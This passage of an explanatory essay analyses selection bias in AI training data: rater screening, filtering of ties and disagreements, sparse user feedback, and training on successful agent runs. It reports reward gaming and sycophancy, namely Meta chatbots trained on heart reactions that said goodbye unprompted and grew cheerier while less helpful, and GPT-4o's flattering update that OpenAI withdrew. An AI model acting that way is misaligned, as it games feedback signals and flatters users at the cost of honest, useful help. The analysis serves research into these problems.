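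These results are fairly good evidence that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of a few people. But InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with quite different values could agree about it, and the five-group test used only raters from the screened pool. Neither check shows how people outside the two companies' workforces would judge contested answers.

### A pass mark of eight out of ten

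Suppose that 1,000 people apply to be raters. Of these, 300 belong to a group whose members agree with the developer's labels 60 percent of the time, and the other 700 agree 90 percent of the time. The developer asks each applicant ten questions and hires everyone who matches its labels on at least eight. If an applicant's answers are independent and a is the rate of agreement, the chance of passing is

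P(pass) = 45a⁸(1 − a)² + 10a⁹(1 − a) + a¹⁰

| | Applicants | Chance of passing | Hired | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 300 | 16.7% | 50 | 7% |
| Everyone else | 700 | 93.0% | 651 | 93% |

The group shrinks from 30 percent of applicants to 7 percent of raters. Suppose everyone in the group prefers answer A to a prompt and everyone else prefers B. Among applicants, B would win 70 percent of comparisons, a lead of 0.85 points in reward-model score. Among the hired raters, it would win 93 percent, a lead of about 2.6 points.

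A longer test would exclude almost everyone in the group, although longer tests are normally better. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, fewer than one in 10,000 members would pass.

Counting the group's members among the hired raters can understate the loss. Suppose half the group agrees with the developer 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent, so the average is still 60. With the ten-question test, the group would then make up 18 percent of the raters, which looks better, but nearly all of them would come from the half that usually agrees with the developer. Weighting them up to 30 percent would restore the group's share but not the missing opinions, because the recorded features don't include a rater's tendency to agree with the developer, just as they didn't include the loan officer's hunch.

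The test also cannot distinguish dissent from carelessness. A rater who shares the majority's views but guesses on three quarters of the questions will match the developer's labels 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60 percent of the time, the same score as a careful member of the dissenting group.

### Skips, ties and disagreements

Hired raters don't label everything they see. OpenAI told its raters to skip tasks that were very unclear, and generally those that needed expertise they lacked. Both rules make such prompts less likely to be labelled, even though real users send them. Raters still marked about 8 percent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, so the rules didn't remove every unclear prompt.

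OpenAI encouraged raters to record a tie when two answers were about equally good, and dropped the ties before training. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' public documentation, reports that in 2022 Anthropic left out comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest available preference.

Ties are common. *ResponseRank* reports that 26 percent of the judgements are ties in a filtered version of MultiPref, a public dataset in which four raters judge each pair. Dropping ties makes preferences look stronger. If 35 raters prefer answer A, 15 prefer answer B and 50 see no difference, dropping the ties gives a 70 percent preference for A. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives 60 percent.

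Disagreement affects even more of the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters chose different winners in about 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs, not counting pairs where every rater had only a slight preference or none. A developer that keeps only the pairs raters agree on would discard all of these.

To see what that does to the reward, suppose that each rater prefers A with probability p, independently of the others, and the developer keeps a pair only if all k raters agree. They all choose A with probability pᵏ and all choose B with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Among the pairs that survive, the odds in favour of A are

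pᵏ / (1 − p)ᵏ = [p / (1 − p)]ᵏ

The log-odds after filtering are k times the log-odds before. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are the difference between the two answers' scores, so filtering multiplies every difference by k. With p = 0.7 and three raters, all three choose A with probability 0.343 and B with probability 0.027. The developer keeps 37 percent of such pairs, and A wins 93 percent of those.

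| True preference for A | Pairs kept | Preference after filtering | Score lead before | Score lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 28% | 77% | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| 70% | 37% | 93% | 0.85 | 2.54 |
| 80% | 52% | 98% | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 2.20 | 6.59 |

Under these assumptions the filter never changes which answer wins, so a developer that merely picks the top-scoring answer to each prompt loses nothing from the stretching. With the drift penalty, however, the stretching matters:

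E[k · r] − β · KL = k · (E[r] − (β/k) · KL)

Stretching the reward by a factor of k has the same effect as dividing β by k. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a 1-point scoring error raised an answer's chance from one in a million to 2 percent. If filtering by three raters increases the error to 3 points, the answer's chance exceeds 99 percent. The developer could triple β to compensate, or find a suitable value by experiment, as long as it judges the results by something other than the stretched reward.

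But changing β does not restore the contested pairs. An evenly split pair survives 25 percent of the time and a pair with 90 percent agreement survives 73 percent, so filtering roughly triples the weight of the clear-cut pairs relative to the contested ones. As with the straight line fitted to loan losses, a different mix of cases can change what the model learns. If accuracy settles the clear-cut pairs and tone settles the contested ones, the reward model will learn a lot about accuracy from the filtered data and much less about tone. The developer also loses the evidence that people disagreed about tone.

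Screening and filtering compound each other. In the example of 1,000 applicants, a view held by 30 percent of the applicants is held by only 7 percent of the raters. If the developer then keeps only pairs on which three randomly chosen raters agree, the label reflects that view in about one in 2,000 of the remaining pairs.

### What developers have disclosed since

Outsiders can work out such effects for InstructGPT because OpenAI published its procedure. Chalkidis examined the documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that most of the useful detail dates from 2022 and 2023. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 described tests of grammar, reading comprehension, judgement on sensitive topics and agreement with the company's quality criteria, but didn't make clear whether people comparing answers took these tests or only those writing model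 answers. In May 2025, Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude 4 that several data-work platforms engage and manage its raters, but didn't describe how the raters are screened. OpenAI's August 2025 documentation for GPT-5 had nothing on the subject.

Chalkidis suggests several reasons, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and agents, and growing use of AI judges. Whatever the cause, outsiders can't estimate how likely different people were to become raters, so they can't correct for it.

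Public datasets and reports on smaller projects give a better view of recent practice:

- NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with three to five judging each sample. It left a sample out of reward-model training if even the three closest judgements differed by more than 2 points.
- *Omni-Reward* (2025) relied on a small group of PhD students. The team removed 15 percent of samples because the raters reached no consensus, and another 23 percent because the criteria for judging were too vague or too specific.
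- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used models to check labels that no person had verified. It kept a pair only if the label matched the choice of a reward model trained on human-verified data, and also matched either AI judges or the best current reward model.
- The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes human raters who saw a ranking from the latest reward models before giving their own.

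NVIDIA said raters may have disagreed strongly because the task was too subjective or because they had missed something important. The 2-point rule excludes samples in both cases. That removes raters' errors, but it also removes subjective disagreement, which is information about what people want. NVIDIA released the excluded samples along with the rest, so other researchers can examine what the filter removed.

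The Skywork and Seed procedures both make it less safe to assume that judgements are independent. If models trained on similar data vote on a label, or raters follow a ranking they have already seen, their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right. The reward model's predictions still become more confident, because dissenting labels are removed or never given.

### Why developers screen at all

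Careless labels also distort what a reward model learns. Suppose that 90 percent of attentive raters prefer A, but 40 percent of all judgements are random guesses. The recorded preference for A is then 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 percent, and A's lead in learned reward falls from 2.2 to about 1. Guessing shrinks large leads proportionally more than small ones, so a larger β or a different scale wouldn't fully correct the distortion. Keeping only the comparisons on which three raters agree overcorrects, because it raises the recorded preference from 74 percent to 96, above the attentive raters' 90.

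Shortcuts do more damage than guesses because they push in one direction. Suppose 60 percent of attentive raters prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30 percent of all raters don't read and always pick the longer one. The longer answer then wins 0.7 × 40 + 30 = 58 percent of the time, which reverses the true preference. Keeping only the comparisons on which three raters agree would raise that to 72 percent, so the developer needs to find the raters who aren't reading. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that checks based on agreement don't remove a bias that raters share, and this limitation also applies to shared fatigue or distress.

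There is good evidence that raters can be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the same person's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time. That figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

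### What happens when inconsistent raters go

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what a developer would get by removing inconsistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random set of the same rater's scores

A value near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme are as scattered as scores drawn at random from everything that person rated. Raters with below-average scatter rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on the 100-point scale. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore reduces noise but also removes many of the more permissive raters.

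The researchers report that filtering raters flips the majority verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6 percent of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared the majority verdict with that of the full pool. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from consistent raters and for 11 when they drew only from inconsistent ones. The 18.6 percent may combine the two groups. If so, removing inconsistent raters alone would flip about 11 percent. Either figure is large for a step that developers usually regard as data cleaning.

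It is harder to say whether the filtered verdicts are better, because the measure counts any spread within a theme as inconsistency, even when it reflects careful reading. For example, a rater who gives 10 to questions about preventing self-harm and 90 to requests for methods looks erratic, while one who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm looks perfectly consistent. Part of the 13-point gap could therefore come from removing people who judge case by case. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting on this measure improves the resulting reward model.

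They also tried to predict inconsistency from raters' age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits, but none of these had more than a small effect. In their statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the variation in inconsistency, while stable differences between raters accounted for only about a tenth. So a developer can't screen out unreliable raters by background or psychological traits, and dismissing individual raters would leave most of the inconsistency in place.

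A demographic audit could also miss this filter, because the filter could make the pool's judgements stricter while leaving the mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups almost unchanged. The earlier test of agreement with the developer would at least show up in an audit as a shortage of people from one group, unless those who passed were unusually close to the developer's views.

Repeating questions is a more direct way to find careless raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of items twice, far enough apart that the rater won't remember the first answer. At 50 cents a judgement, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. In the screening example, the dissenter and the rater who guesses three quarters of the time both agreed with the developer on 60 percent of items. If shown the same items again, a dissenter with settled views would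 give the same answers, but the guesser would do so only about 53 percent of the time. Repeats can't detect a rater who consistently misunderstands the question, and a rater may change an answer because the question is hard.

### What raters are for

Whether it is a mistake to exclude dissenters depends on whose judgement the reward model is supposed to learn. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

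- Under extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider.
- Under evidence, raters help the designers find something out, such as whether a claim is true or what a community considers offensive.
- Under authority, raters have standing to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

The pass mark of eight out of ten is sound under extension, because the developer's judgement is the target and a rater who departs from it is wrong by definition. The pass mark raises average agreement with the developer's labels from 81 percent among all 1,000 applicants to 88 percent among those hired.

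Under authority, the same test distorts the result, because the target is now the public's judgement. If the applicants represent the public, a group that makes up 30 percent of the population ends up with 7 percent of the say, because many of its members are rejected for disagreeing with the organisation they were supposed to instruct. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because picking raters for agreement destroys the independence their authority depends on.

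When ratings serve as evidence, the choice of raters and the handling of disagreement depend on the question. To find out whether a medication dose is correct, a developer should test raters for medical knowledge, and agreement among those who qualify is reassuring. To find out what a community finds offensive, the developer needs either a representative sample or people who know that community well. If the group in the example recognises insults that the developer misses, the pass mark excludes the people with the best information. Dropping disagreements would also be a mistake, because the developer is trying to estimate the share of people who take offence.

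Coyne reads InstructGPT mainly as a case of extension, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences as well as its raters'. But OpenAI also asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which suggests that it wanted evidence it didn't have as well. Anthropic's 2022 work is closer to the evidence role, because Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, although it banned a few for very poor work. "Jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, is an example of authority. It models each rater separately and requires the developer to state which groups decide and in what proportions.

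Problems also arise when a developer's description of its raters doesn't match how it chose them. A company that hires raters who agree with its own staff, and then presents their judgements as the public's, appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control of it. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2, for example, says that this stage of training brings the model into harmony with human values, but Chalkidis found nothing in it about how the company hired or screened raters, so readers can't tell whose values those were.

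Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. A developer could hire raters who share its taste to judge the assistant's tone, experts to judge factual accuracy, and randomly selected people to judge whether the assistant should take sides in a political controversy. Training still needs a single reward, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each set of judgements when they conflict. Coyne notes that this decision raises the same question of whether designers, evidence or representatives should settle it.

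## Which users leave feedback on a chatbot

Developers pay raters for their judgements, but users of a released chatbot can ignore the rating buttons, and nearly all do. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite a figure in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1 percent of the company's chatbot messages received a heart, which users add by pressing and holding a message.

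A developer can infer very little from so few reactions about whether the other answers satisfied users. If 1 percent of answers get a thumbs-up and 1 percent get a thumbs-down, the share that satisfied the user could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. The outcome can also influence selection directly, because users decide whether to react after seeing the answer, whereas a loan officer decides whether to lend before anyone knows if the borrower will repay.

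### Correcting search clicks for position

Search engines had a similar problem with clicks. Users click mostly on the top results, partly because those results are better and partly because many users never look further down. Engineers who treat every unclicked result as irrelevant will therefore underrate pages that earlier rankings put low.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, assume in their simplest model that a user clicks on a result if and only if the user looks at it and finds it relevant. The chance that a user looks at a result depends only on its rank. Suppose a page is relevant to half of all searchers, and 80 percent of users look at the top result but only 20 percent look at the fifth. The page then gets clicks from 40 percent of users when ranked first and 10 percent when ranked fifth. Inverse propensity weighting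 counts each click 1.25 times when the page is first and 5 times when it is fifth, which gives 50 percent in both cases.

To score a new ranking, Joachims and colleagues add up, over all the clicked results,

(rank in the new ranking) / (chance that the user looked at the old rank)

A lower total is better because it means relevant pages are nearer the top. The sum includes only clicked results, so nobody has to decide whether an unclicked page was irrelevant or unseen. Like other uses of inverse propensity weighting, the method requires overlap and labels that are missing at random.

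Engineers can measure how likely users are to look at each position with a small experiment that randomly swaps lower results into first place. A page's relevance doesn't change when it moves, so if its click rate is 40 percent in first place and 10 percent in a lower position, users are four times as likely to look at first place. Engineers need only these ratios, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which ranking has the lowest total. Joachims and colleagues also tried the method on a working search engine, where it substantially improved the results.

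This experiment has no direct equivalent for chatbots. A search engine can show the same page in two positions, but a chatbot developer can't show the same answer to the same user and change only the user's willingness to react, because that willingness depends on the user and the answer itself. For example, people copy code more readily than sympathetic messages, and a developer can't replace one with the other without also changing how good the answer is.

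### Two explanations for the same silence

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a similar model to chatbots. A user copies an answer only if the user is satisfied and also acts on it:

copy = satisfied × acts

Satisfaction and willingness to act are each 0 or 1, which gives four groups of users. The table shows how 1,000 users who receive similar answers might divide among these groups under two explanations of the same data. In both explanations, the two factors are unrelated.

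| Group | Copies the answer? | 80% satisfied, 25% act | 25% satisfied, 80% act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, acts | Yes | 200 | 200 |
| Satisfied, doesn't act | No | 600 | 50 |
| Dissatisfied, would have acted | No | 50 | 600 |
| Dissatisfied, wouldn't have acted | No | 150 | 150 |

In both cases, the developer sees that 200 users copied the answer and 800 gave no response. Under the first explanation, 75 percent of the silent users are satisfied, and under the second only 6 percent are. Some of the 800 may have closed the window before finishing the answer. As with the loan officer's hunch, more data of the same kind wouldn't help the developer choose between the explanations.

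If only satisfied users copy an answer, those who don't copy it may be satisfied or not. Statisticians call working with such data learning from positive and unlabelled cases. The usual methods assume that all satisfied users are equally likely to react. If some kind of answer satisfies everyone, its reaction rate equals that likelihood. For example, if 50 percent of users copy such answers, a copy rate of 40 percent for another kind of answer would mean that 80 percent of users were satisfied, and a rate of 4 percent would mean 8 percent. The 8 percent estimate could be badly wrong for casual conversation, which people seldom copy even when they enjoy it. If only 5 percent of satisfied users copy small talk, a copy rate of 4 percent means that 80 percent were satisfied.

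These differences matter less when they depend only on the prompt. Suppose that two answers to one prompt satisfy 80 and 40 percent of users. If half of satisfied users copy the answer, the copy rates are 40 and 20 percent. If only 2 percent do, the rates are 1.6 and 0.8 percent. The better answer has the higher copy rate in both cases. But a policy trained to maximise the copy rate gains 20 percentage points from choosing it in the first case and only 0.8 in the second, so training concentrates on prompts where users copy answers more often.

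When users copy some kinds of answer more readily than others, the worse of two answers to the same prompt can have the higher copy rate. If a block of code satisfies 50 percent of users and half of those users copy it, its copy rate is 25 percent. If an explanation satisfies 80 percent and a tenth of those users copy it, its copy rate is 8 percent.

### ImplicitRM and its claim to be unbiased

The ICML paper's method, ImplicitRM, tries to estimate satisfaction and willingness to act separately. It trains two small neural networks on top of a language model. One estimates s, the chance that an answer satisfies the user, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user acts. Training alternates between two steps:

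1. Use the current estimates to calculate how likely each case is to belong to each of the four groups. A copied answer certainly satisfied its user. For a silent user, the chance of satisfaction is s(1 − t) / (1 − st).
2. Update both networks using those probabilities as labels. A silent user with a 75 percent chance of satisfaction counts as three quarters of a positive example and one quarter of a negative one.

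This procedure maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed copies and silences under the model. The paper proves that the resulting loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss calculated from users' true satisfaction. However, the theorem holds only if the estimated group probabilities are correct. In the example, the developer would already need to know whether 75 or 6 percent of silent users were satisfied.

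The likelihood can't supply that knowledge, because it depends only on the product st. The training steps can't either, because they leave any pair of rates whose product is 0.2 unchanged. If training starts from the first explanation, the updated satisfaction rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and if it starts from the second, the updated rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25. If s and t both start at 50 percent, they stay equal and settle at about 45 percent, whichever explanation is true.

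Separating satisfaction from willingness to act requires an assumption about how they differ. For instance, some features of an answer might affect only satisfaction and others only willingness. The data could then show how satisfaction varies between answers, and a single known satisfaction rate would fix the overall level. Search ranking has this structure because rank affects whether users look at a page and content affects whether it is relevant. ImplicitRM gives both of its networks the same text and the same design, so nothing in the training objective determines which network represents satisfaction. With varied text, the result can depend on the networks' starting values and on which patterns they can represent.

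### What the ImplicitRM experiments tested

The experiments used three datasets in which every answer already had a quality or safety score. The researchers split the scores at the median into good and bad, hid many of the good labels to imitate users who leave no feedback, and tested whether each method could recover the original labels. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

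| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | .12 | .15 | .55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | .06 | .15 | .59 |
| Best other method tested | .28 | .48 | .75 |
| ImplicitRM | .31 | .52 | .79 |

Treating silence as dislike is a poor choice. Inverse propensity weighting did even worse on HelpSteer, probably because it was designed for data with both positive and negative labels. The researchers had to supply the negatives by counting silence as dislike, and weighting doesn't correct a wrong label. ImplicitRM's lead over the best alternative was only 3 to 5 points. On HarmBench, a safety test scored by an AI judge, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 93 percent of the prompts when trained with ImplicitRM's rewards, and to 84 percent when trained with rewards that counted silence as dislike.

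The simulated users were much simpler than real ones. Satisfied users always acted at first, and dissatisfied users acted half the time, which had no effect because they never left a copy. The researchers then adjusted the share of visible positives by hiding or revealing them at random. Satisfied users were therefore as likely to leave feedback on a factual question as on casual conversation, although the researchers had developed their method because real users differ in this way. The standard methods assume that all satisfied users are equally likely to leave feedback, and in this simulation that was close to true.

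In one test, the researchers froze the network that estimates willingness to act, and R² on HelpSteer fell from .31 to .22. They take this as evidence that willingness varies between cases. But a frozen estimate would also do badly if willingness were constant and the estimate were wrong.

The researchers also varied the share of good answers with visible feedback from 10 to 90 percent. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM beat the method of treating silence as dislike by about 65 points of R² when the share was 10 percent and by about 10 points when it was 90 percent. So correcting for silence matters most when feedback is rare, but even the lowest share tested is a hundred times the rate of heart reactions at Meta.

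### Adding information about the silent users

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a slightly different problem, in which feedback contains errors and people are most likely to give it on answers they feel strongly about. The method adjusts the loss for the errors and applies inverse propensity weighting to the feedback. The paper reports gains of 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix, another safety test, and 32.7 percent on HarmBench.

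Weights of this kind can correct for some answers getting more reactions than others, but not for some users being more likely than others to react to the same answer. Suppose that 90 percent of users mildly like an answer and 10 percent hate it, and that 1 percent of the first group react, compared with 10 percent of the second. Thumbs-up then come from 0.9 percent of all users and thumbs-down from 1 percent, so most reactions are negative. Every reaction to this answer has the same weight, so reweighting leaves the majority negative.

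*CleanRM* (2026) uses a small number of reliable labels to help correct a larger set of unreliable ones. It estimates how often labels flip in each direction, then adjusts the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. As with ImplicitRM, the theorem holds only if the estimated rates are correct, but here the developer has some direct evidence about them. If a random sample of 100 users all answered a question about whether they were satisfied, and the true satisfaction rate was 80 percent, the estimate would have a standard error of 4 points, which is easily small enough to rule out 25 percent.

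The correction divides by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so it becomes unstable when almost everyone is silent. If only 0.1 percent of satisfied users react and the developer records the rest as dissatisfied, the divisor is 0.001. Small mistakes in the estimated rates can then greatly change the corrected result.

Developers can also randomise which users are asked for feedback, though not which users are willing to give it. In the example with a 20 percent copy rate, suppose an on-screen request raises the share of users who give positive feedback to 40 percent. At least 40 percent of users must then be satisfied, which rules out the explanation in which only 25 percent are. This assumes that the request doesn't lead dissatisfied users to say they are satisfied or change users' opinion of the answer. Chang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that asking too often can reduce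 satisfaction.

### What Meta's models learned from reactions

In Meta's experiments on real users, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, without correcting for selective feedback. They used a million messages and labelled every message without a heart 0. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonds with the AI, and users often gave them when a conversation was ending.

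The researchers then trained two chatbots with this reward, weighted differently in each, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared both with a chatbot trained without this reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on heart reward | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
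| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The chatbots learned to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't asked to leave. A likely explanation is that users react at the end because they have finished, so a goodbye raises the chance of a reaction without improving the answer.

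But the extra goodbyes can't account for most of the increase in hearts. If messages containing "bye" drew hearts at twice the average rate, 2 more of them per 100 messages would raise the total by only about 2 percent. The other visible change was a more cheerful tone. Users may have preferred that tone, or they may just have been more likely to answer a cheerful message with a heart, and the number of hearts can't show which. Meanwhile, average helpfulness scores fell by about 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one.

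Han and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions of changes in how often users gave hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. This doesn't show whether hearts reflect satisfaction. They also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, after controlling for first-day usage. That supports treating hearts as a sign of satisfaction, although enthusiastic people might give more hearts and return more often regardless of the quality of the answers.

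The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Requiring every user to rate every message would remove the advantage that goodbyes have, but it wouldn't fix this problem, because many people would still mark down a refusal they disliked.

A second Meta team found similar problems in chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe four patterns in models trained on users' reactions:

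- Users often skipped an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the answer.
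- The models relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest answer.

Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They used the models only to provide additional scores for ranking candidate answers, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained raters.

One signal is whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. Unlike a thumbs-up, this is available for every answer, so no labels are missing. But it is ambiguous, since a user may leave because the answer was useless or because it solved the problem.

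Chang and colleagues propose mouse and eye movements as another signal that doesn't depend on pressing a button. They recorded 59 paid workers reading answers to 1,336 questions and asked for their opinions of the answers. Reading behaviour raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 55 to 64 percent. The gain came mostly from mouse movements, which followed the eyes more closely on long answers because the workers had to scroll. A developer could collect mouse movements from ordinary users without asking them to rate anything, but would have to assume that these mean the same thing as the movements of workers paid to read and judge.

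### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The ratings may have been only part of the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment.

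OpenAI's account of the case doesn't establish that selection was responsible. Suppose that 20 percent of users prefer a flattering answer and 5 percent of them rate it, while 80 percent prefer a plain answer and only 0.5 percent of them rate it. Users who prefer flattery would then give 71 percent of the ratings, although most users prefer the plain answer. The ratings would look the same if 71 percent of all users preferred flattery and everyone was equally likely to respond. A survey of randomly chosen users would distinguish the two situations. If it confirmed that most users prefer flattery, the developer would need some other reason to avoid it.

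OpenAI does not compare users who rate answers with those who don't. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by usage patterns, which include people who never rate answers, so the test is weak evidence that the update also appealed to people who don't leave ratings. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

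Feedback can also come too early, since a user may approve of advice and later regret following it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and then returned to say they regretted it. The study detected such actions, which conflicted with the users' own values, in 0.018 percent of conversations. It treats this figure as a probable lower bound, because people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

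Survivorship can also bias long-term measures. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users like a chatbot's new personality and 300 dislike it, and that half of the 300 stop using it. A survey of the remaining 850 would find that 82 percent like the personality, compared with 70 percent of the original users. To avoid this, developers need to keep departed users in the calculation.

Nie and colleagues report two measures that treat inactive users differently. Engagement breadth is an average over everyone assigned to a version of the chatbot, including people who never use it during the test week. Engagement depth is the average use among those who use it at all. If half the users send ten messages each and the other half send two, depth is six. If the lighter users all leave, breadth falls but depth rises to ten, even though nobody is using the chatbot more.

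## Training agents only on runs that succeeded

When developers train an agent only on successful runs, they deliberately remove the failures from its training data, whereas users who give up on a chatbot drop out of later surveys on their own. *Marathoner* (2026), which trains agents for very long tasks, used a teacher model, Kimi K3, to attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. The developers then trained their own model to imitate the 40,820 successful runs. If the teacher attempted each task once per harness, they discarded about three quarters of its runs.

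Keeping only successful runs is survivorship, as in the lender's archive of repaid loans. But the developer wants a model that succeeds more often, not an estimate of the failure rate, and selecting successes can serve that aim well.

### What the model learns to imitate

Suppose a model has three approaches to a task and uses some more often than others. Among the passing runs, the share of approach y to task x is

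π₊(y | x) = π(y | x) · p(x, y) / P(x)

where π(y | x) is the approach's share of all runs, p(x, y) is its pass rate and P(x) is the overall pass rate. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce these new shares.

| Approach | Share of all runs | Pass rate | Share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 20% |

The original model passes 45 percent of the time. A model that perfectly imitated its passing runs would pass 54 percent of the time. The new model would still use approach A most, because a common approach with a moderate pass rate produces more passing runs than a rare one that nearly always works. It would never use an approach that the original model never tried.

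Russo (2026) calculates the size of the improvement in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. For a single choice like this one, the relative gain equals the variance of the pass rates divided by the square of their mean. Here that is 0.0405/0.2025, or 20 percent, which raises the pass rate from 45 to 54 percent. The model changes little when the approaches have similar pass rates. In Russo's example, a model chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Imitating its successes raises the overall rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible gain.

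Russo also proves that perfect imitation of successes can't lower the success rate. When the method fails, it leaves the model almost unchanged, which a developer can detect by comparing the old and new models' choices, without running new attempts. The guarantee assumes exact imitation, so it doesn't account for errors from small samples or a poor fit.

The method is closely related to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, multiplies the update from each run by that run's reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, failed runs contribute nothing. Let ℓ be the loss for imitating passing runs and J the average pass rate. Russo shows that at the start of training

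−∇ℓ = ∇J / J

so both methods take their first step in the same direction. They separate after that, because fine-tuning continues to imitate the old model's runs while REINFORCE draws new runs after every update. Neither method penalises failure directly, but unsuccessful approaches still become less likely, since the probabilities of all approaches must add up to 1.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that training a model to imitate only successful runs raises a lower bound on its pass rate. The bound is exact when the new model gives each run the same probability as the old one, and loosens as the two models diverge.

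Keeping only the runs that passed therefore matches the developer's aim as long as they passed because of what the model did. But runs also pass because the task was easy or conditions in the environment happened to be favorable, and a model can't learn to reproduce either of those.

### Easy tasks crowd out hard ones

If an agent makes ten runs at each of three tasks, with pass rates of 80, 20 and 1 percent, the expected numbers of passing runs are 8, 2 and 0.1. On average, about 79 percent of the kept data therefore comes from the easiest task, 20 percent from the middle one and 1 percent from the hardest. The chance that all ten runs at the hardest task fail, leaving it out of the data entirely, is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

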